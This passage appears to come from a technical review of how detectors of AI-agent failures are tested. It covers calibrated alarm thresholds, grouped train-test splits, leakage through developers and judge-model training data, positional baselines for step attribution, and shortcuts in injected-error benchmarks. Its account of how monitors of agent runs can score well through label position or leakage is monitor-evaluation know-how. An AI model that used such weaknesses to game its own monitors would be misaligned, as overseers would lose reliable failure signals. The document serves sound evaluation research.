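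This uncertainty is easy to overlook because the ranking can look stable on very few runs. When Naagarajan and Streif reduced the number of trusted successes from 21 to 5, the AUROC of the internal signal stayed between 0.81 and 0.84, and they conclude that a few tens of successful runs are enough to set up the reference. That conclusion applies to the ranking, but five successes are too few to set a conformal threshold at 10%.

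If meeting the target on average is not enough, a developer can require a threshold that meets it with, say, 95% confidence. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* does this with Learn-then-Test, which uses the calibration data to run a hypothesis test on each candidate threshold. To pass, a threshold must keep both the false-positive rate and the share of failures not flagged in time within set limits. The method then picks the passing threshold that catches the most failures early, or sets no threshold if none passes.

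Twenty-one successful runs are too few to show with 95% confidence that a detector's false-positive rate is below 10%, so refusing to set a threshold for that limit would be right. Even a detector whose true rate is exactly 10% has an 11% chance of raising no alarm on 21 successful runs. Reaching 95% confidence takes 29 successful runs with no false alarms, and more if the developer tests several thresholds or wants to allow for one false alarm.

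## Splitting benchmark traces so that the test set is unseen

When a developer splits a benchmark's traces at random, the test traces are new to the detector, but their tasks, agents and kinds of mistake usually also appear in the training set. This happens because groups of traces share a task, an agent or a labeller. Recognising these shared features then raises the detector's test score.

Suppose that 100 traces come from 25 tasks, each run four times by one agent, and that a developer draws 20 traces at random for testing. Those 20 will cover about 15 tasks. A task is unseen only if all four of its runs land in the test set, and the chance of that is

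$$\binom{20}{4}\Big/\binom{100}{4} \approx 0.0012.$$

If a benchmark has 25 tasks with four runs each, and a random fifth of the traces is held out for testing, there is a 3% chance that the test set contains any task not seen in training. On average, 99.4% of the test traces have another run of the same task in the training set. Holding out half the traces lowers that figure only to 88%.

When runs of the same task appear in both the training and test sets, the harm depends on how well the task predicts the outcome. In *ClawProBench* (Xiao, 2026), agents attempted each of 68 workplace-style tasks three times. On average, they solved 66% of the tasks at least once and 29% all three times, so all three runs had the same outcome on about 63% of tasks (29% always solved and 34% never solved). At these rates, a detector that copied the outcome of another run of the same task by the same agent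 would be right about 75% of the time without reading the trace.

The 25 tasks would behave much like that if the agent always failed six, always solved six, and had an even chance of solving each of the other 13 on any run. A detector that only recognises the task and predicts its usual outcome would then score 74% on the random test set and 50% on new tasks. Recognising the task is easy because the first message of a trace normally states it.

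### What traces share besides the task

All 31 SWE-bench traces in TRAIL come from one agent with one set of instructions, which include a 500-character limit on printed output. TRAIL (Deshpande et al.) shows a breach of that limit as one of its example errors. A detector tuned on some of these traces can learn to flag long printed output. It will find more of it in the remaining traces, but this check is useless on an agent with no such limit.

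Removing the question from a trace does not always hide the task. In the generated part of Who&When, Zhang and colleagues used an algorithm that tailors each team's agent names, prompts and tools to its question, so the names alone may identify the question.

In customer-service benchmarks such as τ-bench, a language model plays the customer, and its behavior affects which runs fail. Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* that several retail failures that their judge missed involved the customer's side of the conversation, such as wrong information or a missing confirmation. If the same simulated customer appears in training and testing, a detector can learn patterns specific to that simulator.

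Training and test labels can also share a source. The same three experts labelled all of Who&When, so their view of which mistake matters most affects the whole set. The effect may be stronger when a program makes the failures. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one behind Who&When) used the language model DeepSeek-R1 to choose a step in a successful run and damage it. The prompt suggests faults such as making a function return nothing or duplicating part of its output. A detector trained on such runs may learn to recognise the kinds of damage DeepSeek-R1 introduces, which would raise its score on a test set made the same way. If a dataset also contains the original successful runs, each original and its damaged copy must stay on the same side of the split, because they are identical up to the damaged step.

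### Collections built on the same tasks

Splitting one collection carefully does not keep the test set unseen if the builders trained the detector on another collection with the same tasks. Several public sets overlap this way. For example, Phan and colleagues used 44 Magentic-One runs and 29 runs from τ-bench's retail domain, all taken from AgentRx, a benchmark of labelled failures listed in the table. Magentic-One also appears in Who&When.

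| Trace sets | Source tasks in common | Agents in common |
|---|---|---|
| TRAIL and Who&When | GAIA | None |
| TRAIL and AgenTracer's training set | GAIA | Smolagents, the framework behind TRAIL's GAIA agent |
| Who&When and AgenTracer's training set | GAIA | AutoGen in training; AG2, its later name, in Who&When |
| Who&When and AgentRx | Possibly some, through Magentic-One's tasks | Magentic-One |
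| The two parts of Who&When | AssistantBench validation questions and up to 30 from GAIA | None |

The last row matters to anyone who tunes a detector on the generated teams in Who&When and tests it on Magentic-One, because both parts draw on the same AssistantBench questions even though the agents differ. MAST, another set of annotated multi-agent failures, overlaps with AgenTracer through MetaGPT, which is one of the frameworks studied in MAST and the source of some of AgenTracer's coding traces.

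AgenTracer and Who&When both draw on GAIA, and there is good reason to suspect that they share questions. Who&When uses GAIA's validation questions. AgenTracer probably does too, because its method of labelling failed runs requires the correct answer to each question, and GAIA publishes answers only for the validation questions. Comparing task identifiers would show whether the sets overlap. If a set has no identifiers, matching the text of the questions works nearly as well, provided the comparison also catches rewordings.

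### Grouping before splitting

A grouped split keeps related traces together and assigns whole groups to training or testing.

1. List every trace with its task, run, agent model, framework and version, benchmark, date, simulated user and labeller. For a damaged run, add the original.
2. Merge tasks that are nearly the same. SWE-bench's bugs come from a dozen Python projects, so two bugs with different identifiers may involve much of the same code.
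3. Decide what the detector's score should support, such as use on new tasks or on a new agent, and choose the groups accordingly.
4. Assign whole groups to training, calibration, validation and testing, with similar proportions of failures in each.
5. Fit everything on the training groups, including text cleaning, feature scaling and the examples in a prompt.
6. Record the test traces and run the frozen detector on them once.

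Framework versions belong in the list because a new version can change the agent's behaviour. Xiao kept the model and the 68 tasks fixed and tested four releases of OpenClaw, the software that runs the agent. The number of tasks that DeepSeek-v4-flash solved in all three attempts ranged from 15 to 25 across the releases, although chance may explain part of the difference.

Researchers can easily break the fifth step without using any labels. Phan and colleagues use a language model to turn "accumulated" traces into rules for spotting suspicious tool outputs, but do not say whether those traces included the 73 runs they later scored. Any overlap probably raised the scores only slightly, because the rules alone flagged just 57% of the failed Magentic-One runs and 31% of the failed retail runs. Deriving the rules from traces outside the 73 runs would rule out any overlap.

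The table below uses an invented corpus of 600 traces to show what is lost with each choice. The corpus covers three benchmarks of 50 tasks each, and each of four agents (two models, each in two frameworks) runs every task once.

| Held out | What a good score supports | Training / test / unused traces |
|---|---|---|
| Random runs | New runs of known tasks by known agents | 480 / 120 / 0 |
| 30 tasks | New tasks from the same benchmarks | 480 / 120 / 0 |
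| One agent model | A new model on known tasks | 300 / 300 / 0 |
| One framework | A new framework on known tasks | 300 / 300 / 0 |
| One model and 30 tasks | A new model on new tasks | 240 / 60 / 300 |
| One model, one framework and 30 tasks | A new agent on new tasks | 120 / 30 / 450 |
| One benchmark | New kinds of task, tools and grading | 400 / 200 / 0 |
| The latest fifth of runs | Later runs, after changes in models, tools and websites | 480 / 120 / 0 |

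Holding out only tasks uses every trace in this corpus. Holding out both a model and tasks leaves half the corpus unused, because runs by the held-out model on training tasks, and runs by the other models on test tasks, share either a task or a model with the training set. Splitting by date leaves tasks from the training set in the test set unless the developer removes them.

The number of test traces also overstates how much a grouped test can show. If a detector's mistakes cluster by task, *n* traces with *m* runs per task carry about as much information as

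$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent traces, where $\rho$ is the correlation between two runs of the same task. In the example with 25 tasks, the correlation between outcomes is 0.48. If the detector's mistakes cluster equally strongly, holding out five tasks gives 20 test traces that are worth about eight, and an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 27 percentage points either way. Rotating the held-out tasks, so that each of the 25 is tested once, narrows the margin to about 12 points. The clustering was there under the random split too, but a margin calculated as if the traces were independent would hide it.

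Three hundred traces from one held-out model give a precise estimate of the detector's score on that model, but almost no information about how much the score varies between models. The same limit applies to agents and benchmarks.

### How published detectors split their traces

Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, divided TRAIL's GAIA traces into 58 for development and 59 for testing, using a fixed random seed. Their detector is a set of prompted judges, each covering one aspect of the agent's work, and each prompt includes one or two labelled examples from the development half. On the test half, the judges together found 267 of 281 annotated errors (95%) and correctly located 241 (86%). A single judge that received a description of the agent found 154 and correctly located 138.

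They also published each judge's scores on both halves, which few papers do.

| Judge | Annotated errors, development / test | F1, development | F1, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consistency | 120 / 140 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Execution efficiency | 140 / 119 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Plan adherence | 61 / 65 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Plan quality | 17 / 14 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Tool selection | 93 / 104 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
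| Tool calling | 129 / 128 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Five of the six judges average 0.80 on both halves, so the prompts show little sign of overfitting to the development traces. The plan-quality judge did much worse on the test half, mainly because its false alarms rose from 7 to 17. A drop this large could be chance, given so few errors of that type and six judges to compare.

These figures support a claim about new traces from the same agent, labelled by the same annotators. The published accuracies are arithmetically consistent only if each judge's verdicts are counted over the annotated errors, 289 in one half and 281 in the other. A false alarm then means that a judge flagged an annotated error belonging to a different judge, and alerts on sound steps aren't counted. The scores therefore don't measure how often the judges would interrupt a run that is going well.

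The scoring method affected the results more than which half of the traces was used. With the same prompts, the tool-calling judge caught 96.9% of the errors in its category when human reviewers scored it, but 78.6% when an automated checker did.

For SWE-bench, Jia and colleagues split the traces into sets of 15 and 16 and used an automatic prompt optimiser. According to the automated checker, the logical-consistency judge found 49.8% of the errors it was meant to catch with the general prompt and 83.1% with the optimised one. Because the optimiser worked on SWE-bench traces, the higher figure shows that the method can be retuned for a new benchmark, although they describe it as generalising to an unseen domain. A user could expect something closer to 49.8% before retuning. Their consistency figures for SWE-bench cover all 31 traces, although the text calls these the test split.

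AgenTracer tests its model on a random tenth of its own data and on Who&When. Its training data cover coding, mathematics and general tasks, with runs from six frameworks. For failed runs, DeepSeek-R1 sees the correct answer and proposes a correction at each step. The system replays the run from that step, and the first correction that leads to success marks the decisive step. The other failures are runs that were deliberately damaged. The random tenth was labelled in the same ways as the training data, and the paper mentions no grouping by task. Several frameworks worked on the same maths benchmarks, so some problems may appear in both the training data and the random tenth.

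Who&When is a harder test because people labelled it and the runs came from other agents. AgenTracer's lead over Claude Sonnet 4 mostly disappears there. Without access to the correct answer, AgenTracer named the right step more often than Claude on its own test data, by 8 percentage points on coding, 12 on mathematics and 6 on general tasks. On Who&When's hand-built system, it got 12 of 58 steps right against Claude's 11, and on the generated systems Claude was ahead by 1.5 points. The changes in agents, labels and tasks could each have contributed to the drop, and the published results don't separate their effects.

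Zhang and colleagues call the Who&When traces unseen by AgenTracer. The runs themselves are unseen, but they report no check for questions shared with the training data. They could test whether shared questions affect the results, without retraining, by scoring AgenTracer separately on questions from GAIA and from AssistantBench, which is not among its training benchmarks. A clear advantage on GAIA would suggest that familiar questions helped, although failures on GAIA's questions may also be easier to diagnose. They should make the comparison within each type of agent system, since the mix of questions differs between types.

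The test sets may differ slightly between models. AgenTracer's scores on mathematics, such as its 57.63% accuracy at naming the step, correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 59, but the stated test set has 63 traces and Claude's scores fit 63. This suggests that four traces are missing from AgenTracer's results. Counting all four as wrong would lower its step accuracy to 54%, which is still above Claude's best of 46%.

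### Freezing a test set

ClawProBench tests agents and includes no failure detectors, but its 68-task holdout is a useful model for keeping a test set fixed. Xiao wrote candidate tasks, checked the grading code with known correct answers, and ran six models on the tasks. He kept tasks if the models disagreed on them or if they revealed something about safety, and he revised or dropped tasks that were broken, ambiguous or too easy. He then fixed the task list and published hashes of the tasks and grading code. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the hash.

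For a detector, the frozen material should include the task identifiers, traces, labels and scoring code. Xiao expects his grading code to need corrections, and labels will need them too. He recommends publishing the hashes from before and after each repair, with the affected results and the reason for rerunning them. Without such a record, a developer could correct only the labels that count against the detector.

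Xiao keeps the tasks on which models disagree, which makes a benchmark better at distinguishing between models but changes its mix of tasks. He calls the result a diagnostic stress set rather than a representative sample. Copying this step for failure detectors would be risky, because a test set made of traces on which existing detectors disagree would give a poor estimate of precision in ordinary use.

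Freezing also can't make a public test set unseen. Xiao says that the holdout is not a permanently private test set, and recommends releasing future tasks in stages or rotating them, with labels showing which entrants had prior exposure.

### Leakage through people

A developer who looks at the test score after every change is using the test set for development, even if no test trace enters the training data. This inflates the result in the same way as picking the best of several detectors. With 60 failed runs and ten prompts that each have a true recall of 0.80, the highest measured recall would exceed 0.80 by about eight percentage points on average if the prompts erred independently. If their scores had a correlation of 0.8, as versions of one prompt might, the excess would be about 3.5 points, which is still as large as many published improvements.

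Reading the individual test errors can do more harm than seeing only the score. Suppose a judge misses 12 of the 60 failures in the test set, and its developer reads them and adds an instruction that catches six. Recall on those 60 rises from 0.80 to 0.90. On new traces it might rise by as much, or not at all if the instruction describes peculiarities of the six. Recall on the old test set would be 0.90 in either case, so the developer needs new failures to measure the gain.

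In Jia and colleagues' study, two annotators read the errors in both halves and assigned each to one or more judges, and a third checked the assignments. Scoring required this, but it would become a leak if any of them then revised the judges' definitions or prompts. Such a leak would be hard to see in the results, because prompts written with knowledge of both halves would also score about equally on both. The close match in the table is reassuring only if the prompts were final before anyone who worked on them read the test errors. Jia and colleagues also selected judges for further optimisation, to improve consistency, if their scores varied too much between repeated runs. On GAIA, they measured that variation on the 59 test traces, so those traces influenced which judges were selected.

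A dated history of prompts shows whether the developer changed them after the first test, and an independent group that holds the labels can count how often the developer submits results. But nobody can check what a developer remembers from reading a public dataset, or how many unsuccessful versions stayed on a private computer. Having someone else collect and label the final test traces avoids most of these problems.

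### Leakage through a judge model's training data

A prompted judge may have been trained on the test set. TRAIL, Who&When and many of the GAIA answers are public, so any of them could be in the training data of a later language model.

Memorised answers help a judge detect failed runs more than they help it find the faulty step, while memorised labels would help with both. A judge that knows the answer to a GAIA question can tell whether a run failed by checking the agent's final answer, without following its work. In the AgenTracer paper's tests, giving GPT-4.1 the correct answer raised its step accuracy on Who&When's generated systems from 21.9% to 29.5%, but left it at 3.4% on the hand-built system.

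The simplest way to check whether the judge has seen the test set is to compare its training cut-off with the test set's release date. An earlier cut-off is good evidence that the judge has not seen the labels, but it may still have seen the source tasks, which can be years older than the traces. If the cut-off is later, the comparison shows only that exposure was possible. A tester can also give the judge the first half of an annotation and ask for the rest. An exact continuation is strong evidence of memorisation, but a failure to continue does little to rule out exposure, since a model can benefit from text that it cannot reproduce.

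Comparing scores on older and newer traces can mislead, because newer traces usually also come from different agents and tasks. The membership test described earlier had a similar flaw and appeared to find training data where there was none. A better test is to rewrite the same tasks with new names, numbers and answers, run the agent again, and see whether the judge does worse. The main expense is labeling the new runs.

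Low scores can make it unlikely that a model has memorised the labels. GPT-5.4 came out after TRAIL, yet when it processed each trace in a single pass, its joint accuracy stayed below 15% on both parts of the benchmark. A model that had memorised the annotations should have scored much higher. GPT-5.4 could still have memorised the GAIA answers or the SWE-bench fixes.

Developers of large models rarely publish enough detail about their training data to show whether a judge model has already seen the test data. The best protection is a set of tasks written after the judge's training cut-off, with traces and labels that have never been public. Even these may not stay private if the judge runs on another company's servers, because each test sends that company the traces, and its terms of use determine whether it may keep them or train on them.

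## Testing on attribution: how the task differs from detection

A detector can be good at telling failed runs from successful ones and still be poor at finding where a failed run went wrong. Every run in an attribution test has failed, so there are no successful runs to flag by mistake. The detector must choose one step, often out of thirty or more, and the step that looks worst may just be the result of an earlier mistake.

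Suppose a developer has tuned a detector to recognise kinds of error, such as failed tool calls and invented facts. In the hypothetical run below, three agents must count the paintings by women that a museum bought in 2019. The answer is 19, and only the museum's online catalogue records the artists' gender.

| Step | Agent | What the agent does | What comes back | Detector's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
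| 1 | Planner | Chooses the annual report as the source | Plan accepted | 0.12 |
| 2 | Browser | Downloads the report | 84 pages | 0.05 |
| 3 | Coder | Extracts the table of purchases | 63 rows with title, artist and date | 0.08 |
| 4 | Coder | Filters the table by gender | "Column not found" | 0.91 |
| 5 | Coder | Runs a script that guesses gender from first names | 22 | 0.47 |
| 6 | Planner | Answers 22 | End of run | 0.20 |

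The detector raises an alert at a threshold of 0.70, and the run did fail, so the detection is correct. For attribution, the detector's highest score falls on the coder at step 4. Who&When labels the earliest action whose correction would have saved the run, which is the planner's choice of the annual report as the source at step 1, so the detector has the wrong step and the wrong agent. The tool error it found is real, but any coder working from that report would have hit it.

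In long runs, mistakes often follow from earlier ones. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, sorted 6,967 mistakes that agents made in software engineering, computer use and science. Invalid actions were the most common, but most of them followed from an earlier error, and the mistakes that started a failure were usually in reasoning or planning. A step was 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. A language model decided which mistakes were original and which were consequences, and a second model agreed with it only moderately (Cohen's κ of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

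A detector that scores every step needs a rule for choosing one step as its answer. It can name the first step it flags. Suppose it flags 80% of decisive steps and 5% of sound ones, independently. If the decisive step is the tenth, the chance that the detector flags none of the nine earlier steps is $0.95^9$, or 63%. It flags the tenth in 80% of those runs, so it names the right step in 50% of all runs. If the decisive step is the thirtieth, that falls to 18%. The detector can instead name the step with the highest score, which avoids most false alarms but often picks a consequence of the mistake rather than the mistake itself. If the original mistake and three consequences are equally likely to score highest, the detector is right a quarter of the time. The developer has to choose between these rules using traces outside the test set.

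Attribution compares the scores of steps within one run, whereas detection compares scores between runs. A score that drifts upwards as the conversation gets longer may still rank runs of similar length correctly, and so have a high AUROC for detection, even though its highest value will nearly always be at the last step.

*AgentAtlas* (2026) reports a large gap between exact accuracy and accuracy within one step of the label, and attributes it to some models picking the observation where an error becomes visible, while the label marks the decision that caused it. Reporting both figures helps to separate this difference in convention from a real failure to find the error, as long as any baseline gets the same one-step tolerance.

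### How benchmarks label the decisive step

Benchmarks would label the museum run differently because their labelling rules differ. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TraceElephant, 220 failed traces labelled with the point where failure became inevitable. If a later agent was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, that agent's step gets the label. In their benchmark, Traverse, Rahman and colleagues label the first step that was wrong on the evidence available at the time. Naagarajan and Streif label the action that put the goal out of reach or, if there was none, the point where the agent gave up.

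| Labelling rule | Decisive step in the museum run | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 1 | Choosing the catalogue would have saved the run |
| Traverse | 5 | At step 1 the planner could not know that the report lacked gender; at step 5 the coder knew and guessed |
| TraceElephant | 6, if checking results is the planner's job | The planner could still have rejected the guess |
| Naagarajan and Streif | 5 | No action put the goal out of reach, so the label goes to the last tool call |

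People applying the same rule agree fairly well, though far from perfectly. Two annotators for Traverse reached a κ of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where the first one was. In TraceElephant's first round, Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step. Under Traverse's rule, a mistake must take the run off any path that could still solve the task, yet agents went on to solve the task in 30.5% of runs after a first mistake.

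Most human labels rest on a judgement about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The annotators of *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) had to find the earliest step that directly caused the failure, but were not required to test their answer by changing that step and rerunning the agent. Because the runs were long, averaging 120 steps on coding tasks, they also received suggestions from language models before they began. These suggestions may bias the labels towards steps that models tend to pick, which would favour prompted judges over other detectors.

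Injecting an error removes much of the guesswork from labelling. *Who&When Pro* (2026) replays the opening of a successful run exactly, injects a failure, and lets the agent continue. This produced 12,326 failed runs from 26 benchmarks, covering text, images and video. *Aegis* (2025) also starts from successful runs, uses a language model to introduce errors, and keeps only the runs that then fail. It labels each run with the agents it targeted and the errors it introduced. It sets the original agents' temperature to zero and fixes their random seed, so a failure is unlikely to be due to chance. The label is then a known cause of the failure, but a later agent might have been able to repair the damage. If so, TraceElephant's rule could give a different answer for the same run.

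Counterfactual replay checks whether a failure had a point of no return. On τ-bench, where success depends on the final state of a database, Naagarajan and Streif run this check without calling a language model.

1. Apply the benchmark's reference actions to a fresh database and record the final state.
2. Replay the failed run up to its first step, then apply the reference actions.
3. If the database reaches the recorded state, the goal was still within reach, so repeat with one more step of the failed run.
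4. The first step after which the reference actions no longer reach that state is the decisive step.

Only 66 of 596 failures, or 11.1%, had a step after which the reference actions would no longer have worked. The share was 36.4% for airline tasks and 2.3% for retail. In the other 530 runs, the reference actions would still have worked at the end, usually because the agent had stopped without finishing. For those runs, the label marks the point where the agent gave up, by convention.

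The share of failures in which replay confirmed a decisive step varied widely between environments. It was 87.4% of 199 failures in τ²-bench's telecom domain and 63.3% of 60 in retail. For 198 coding runs from SWE-bench Verified, it was 7.6% when the repaired code had to pass its test suite and 52.4% when the reference patch only had to still be applicable. Naagarajan and Streif also checked the method on τ²-bench by replaying runs to their full length and comparing the verdicts with the benchmark's own. They left out the airline domain because the verdicts matched on only 80 of 100 runs there, compared with all 100 in telecom.

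"Out of reach" here means that one fixed list of reference actions can no longer achieve the goal. An agent that changes a delivery address by mistake may be able to change it back, but the reference actions don't include that correction, so replay would count the goal as lost. The 66 confirmed steps may therefore include some mistakes the agent could have undone.

Replay is harder when a language model must generate the rest of the run, because a second attempt can succeed by luck. According to *ReplayRCA* (2026), unguided reruns repaired 6.90% of the failures in the SymFail dataset. At that rate, replaying a failed run once from each of 20 steps would produce at least one lucky success in 76% of runs, if the attempts were independent. This matters for AgenTracer's training data, in which Zhang and colleagues mark the first correction that leads to success. Comparing several reruns with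 the correction against several without it would separate a real repair from luck. *ReplayRCA* also notes that a repair can work even if it is not made at the earliest cause. In the museum run, switching to the catalogue at step 4 would have worked as well as choosing it at step 1.

A single label also leaves out a trace's other errors. Naagarajan and Streif found more than one annotated error span in 81.1% of 143 TRAIL traces, with an average of four. A detector built on TRAIL learns to find all of these errors. If it is then tested against one decisive step, any other error it correctly finds is counted as wrong.

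### Correcting for the position of the label

Labels cluster at certain positions in a run, so a method can score well by picking a likely position without analysing the run. Naagarajan and Streif propose a correction that needs only three things for each run: the labelled step, the number of steps and the method's answer.

1. Number each run's *n* steps from 0. Score three rules that name the first step, 0, the middle step, $(n-1)/2$ rounded to a whole number, and the last step, $n-1$. For reference, compute the accuracy of a random guess, which is the average of $1/n$.
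2. Divide the runs at random into two halves. Choose the best of the three rules on one half and score it on the other. Repeat this over many random divisions and average the scores to get $A_{\text{pos}}$.
3. Subtract this from the method's accuracy to get the positional lift, $L = \text{Acc} - A_{\text{pos}}$.
4. Resample the runs with replacement many times to get a 95% interval for *L*, and run a paired permutation test against the same positional rule.
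5. If there are several methods or benchmarks, correct the results for the number of comparisons. Count a method as better than its baseline only if its lift is still positive and significant.

On Who&When's 58 hand-built runs, the text-based method, which looks for signs such as errors, retries and repetition, found the labelled step in 10. Always naming the last step found it in 7, about five percentage points fewer. The two methods' predictions differed only on the three runs that make up this gap. If each method were equally likely to be right when they disagreed, the text-based method would have a one in eight chance of being right all three times, so the result is weak evidence that it does better than always naming the last step.

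On the τ-bench splits where agents mostly give up, always blaming the last step for the failure is far more accurate than reading the run to find the step responsible. The last column below shows the accuracy of Naagarajan and Streif's own method, which picks the step with the most abnormal activations.

| Agent and domain | Failed runs | Random step | Always last | Most abnormal step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
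| Llama 8B, airline | 34 | 50% | 88% | 53% |
| Llama 8B, retail | 110 | 31% | 96% | 12% |
| Llama 70B, airline | 39 | 14% | 67% | 31% |

Fourteen of the smaller agent's 34 airline runs and 13 of its 110 retail runs have only one step, so any method gets them right. The published accuracies imply that the activation method found the labelled step in 4 of the 20 airline runs with more than one step, and in none of the 97 such retail runs. Leaving single-step runs out of the attribution score would show this low accuracy on longer runs.

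Part of the gap comes from the labelling convention. On the 70B agent's runs of six steps or more, a GPT-4o judge picked one of the first two steps in 18 of 32 cases and the labelled step in six. Another judge, Mistral-24B, was given a prompt explaining that when an agent abandons a run, the label goes on the step where it gives up. The judge's accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on the 8B airline runs and from 5% to 31% on the 70B runs. Without the explanation, it had been picking early causes instead of the later step where the agent gave up. Even with the explanation, it was less accurate than the rule that picks the last step.

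When Naagarajan and Streif kept only failures with a decisive step that replay could confirm, the best positional rule did little better than a random guess, scoring 44.2% against 42.5%. The comparison uses only 38 runs, but it supports their explanation that the high baselines come from the give-up convention.

Their full audit covers 30 pairs of a method and its matched baseline. Six pairs remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons, all of them from ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions labelled with the first wrong step. On its easiest part, for example, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model found that step in 52% of solutions, compared with 19% for the best positional rule. None of the pairs tested on agent traces remained significant, including one with a published method that they ran from its released code. This does not rule out real skill at attribution, because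 several of the agent sets are small and the give-up splits leave little room to improve on the baseline.

They also compared ten published Who&When results with the positional rules, using the accuracies in the original papers. Six beat their baselines. On the generated systems, where naming the first step scores 15.9%, RAFFLES scored 51.6%, CORRECT 38.1%, and AgenTracer 42.9% with the correct answer in the prompt and 37.3% without it. On the hand-built system, where naming the last step scores 12.1%, CHIEF scored 29.3% and RAFFLES 27.6%. The intervals for these last two improvements start only two percentage points above the baseline because the sample is small (29.3% is 17 of 58 runs).

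Three rules are a small set to compare against. Always naming the *second* step of a generated run scores 26.0% on held-out runs, more than the best result in the original Who&When paper, 25.4%. RAFFLES, AgenTracer and CORRECT still score above this higher baseline. Anyone repeating the correction should therefore include a rule for every fixed step number and choose among the rules on held-out halves, as before.

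### Clues left by injected errors

The positional correction would have missed a serious flaw in part of Who&When Pro. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined its 311 runs by ALFAgent, an agent that plays a text game. Every run has 30 steps, and the injected errors rarely fall near the end, so naming the final or the penultimate step is right on only two runs. But in 310 of the 311 runs, the step with the injected error is the last one with any written reasoning. A rule that names the last step with reasoning is therefore 99.7% accurate, even though it ignores what the reasoning says.

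A detector can also find the injected step from its wording. Xu and Gao trained a simple word-frequency classifier that scored each step without seeing the rest of the run. On tasks outside its training data, it found the injected step in all 311 ALFAgent runs, and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs by another agent, smolagents, whose reasoning nearly always continues to the end. The classifier may have picked up traces of the injection method, or the text of those steps may state the mistake plainly enough to recognise on its own. Their tests do not distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a high score would not show that a detector can compare one step with another, which the museum run requires.

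Prompted judges relied little on where the reasoning stops. GPT-4.1 found the injected step in 58.8% of ALFAgent runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%. When Xu and Gao filled the empty steps after the error with plausible reasoning, GPT-4.1 lost 4 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9. Four Qwen models fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels scored between 99.7% and 100%, but with the added reasoning, the two 1.5-billion-parameter models lost 98 and 99 points and the two 8-billion-parameter models lost 31 and 36. Before fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model lost only 4.5 points when the same text was added, so most of the loss comes from what the models learned in training.

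Detectors trained on injected errors also need to be tested on natural ones, with a separate score for each kind. On AFTraj, a benchmark that contains both, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that reads one turn at a time each found the labelled turn in 82 of 163 failures, an apparent tie.

| Failures in AFTraj | Number | One-turn classifier | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected | 108 | 65.7% | 48.1% |
| Natural | 55 | 20.0% | 54.5% |
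| All | 163 | 50.3% | 50.3% |

The classifier leads GPT-4.1 by 17.6 points on injected failures and trails it by 34.5 on natural ones, so the two would tie if injected failures made up 34.5/(17.6 + 34.5), or 66%, of the set, which is almost exactly their share in AFTraj. With a larger share of natural failures, GPT-4.1 would be ahead. All the coding failures are injected and most of the natural failures are from other tasks, so the type of task may explain some of the difference between the injected and natural results.

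Scores for naming the responsible agent need a similar check. In Aegis, several agents in one run can be at fault, and blaming every agent gives an F1 of 49.2%, compared with 50.0% for GPT-4.1. When a method must name exactly the right set of agents, blaming every agent is correct in 1.5% of runs and GPT-4.1 is correct in 20.7%. F1 rewards finding the agents at fault so heavily that it obscures how often a method wrongly blames others.

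### Whether the judge has enough information and one right answer

Attribution scores on Who&When may be low partly because its traces record what each agent wrote but omit much of what it received, such as its instructions and the messages in its context. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in Who&When from these traces. TraceElephant therefore stores each agent's full input, its output and tool logs, the system's configuration, and an environment for repeating the run.

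The main comparison uses an agent that searches the trace for evidence. With the full trace, it found the right step in 30% of runs and the right agent in 66%. Without the inputs and configuration, these figures fell to 17% and 54%. The widely quoted 76% improvement is the relative gain in step accuracy, and the absolute gain is 13 percentage points. The relative gain in agent accuracy is 22%.

Letting the method rerun the system to check suspected errors raised average step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. That is 73 correct steps instead of 67 across the 220 traces, a difference that could easily be chance. In both cases, the method had the task's correct answer. Without it, step accuracy was 26.1% from the trace alone and 27.6% with reruns.

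A score on TraceElephant means little without a description of the input the detector received. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong* (2026), for instance, tests on these traces but discards the recorded inputs to match the format of Who&When. This is a fair test of a detector that reads only outputs, but the result is not comparable with the 30.3% above. A developer whose detector was built on outputs could test it with and without the recorded inputs to see whether it can use the extra information.

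Kim and colleagues (2026) object to using a single label in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. Their benchmark, MP-Bench, has 289 runs from 121 agent configurations. Three experts independently marked every step they thought helped cause the failure, gave a reason, and described what the agent should have done instead. The experts differed in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first and fault it for writing code, while another might accept either approach. MP-Bench keeps these differences and ranks the steps by how many experts marked them.

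In and colleagues report that language models, sampled several times, find many of the steps that the experts marked and give reasons close to theirs. They conclude that models score near random on Who&When because the benchmark assumes a single right answer, not because the models lack ability. Their argument that more than one answer can be valid is convincing, but scoring several attempts against several answers also raises the score of a method with no skill. If the experts together marked three steps in a ten-step run, one random guess would hit a marked step 30% of the time, and five different random guesses would include at least one 92% of the time. The scores need to be compared with a random baseline that makes the same number of guesses.

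Some of the disagreement may also come from the instructions. MP-Bench deliberately gave its experts no guidance on which point of view to take. TraceElephant, which uses the same two multi-agent systems, gave its annotators a precise rule and got moderate to substantial agreement. But such a rule can make annotators agree on one step even when fixing another would also be useful. For a detector that lists several suspected errors, MP-Bench is probably the fairest of these tests, since it does not penalise reporting an error that one expert accepts and another rejects.

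### Testing a detector built on other labels

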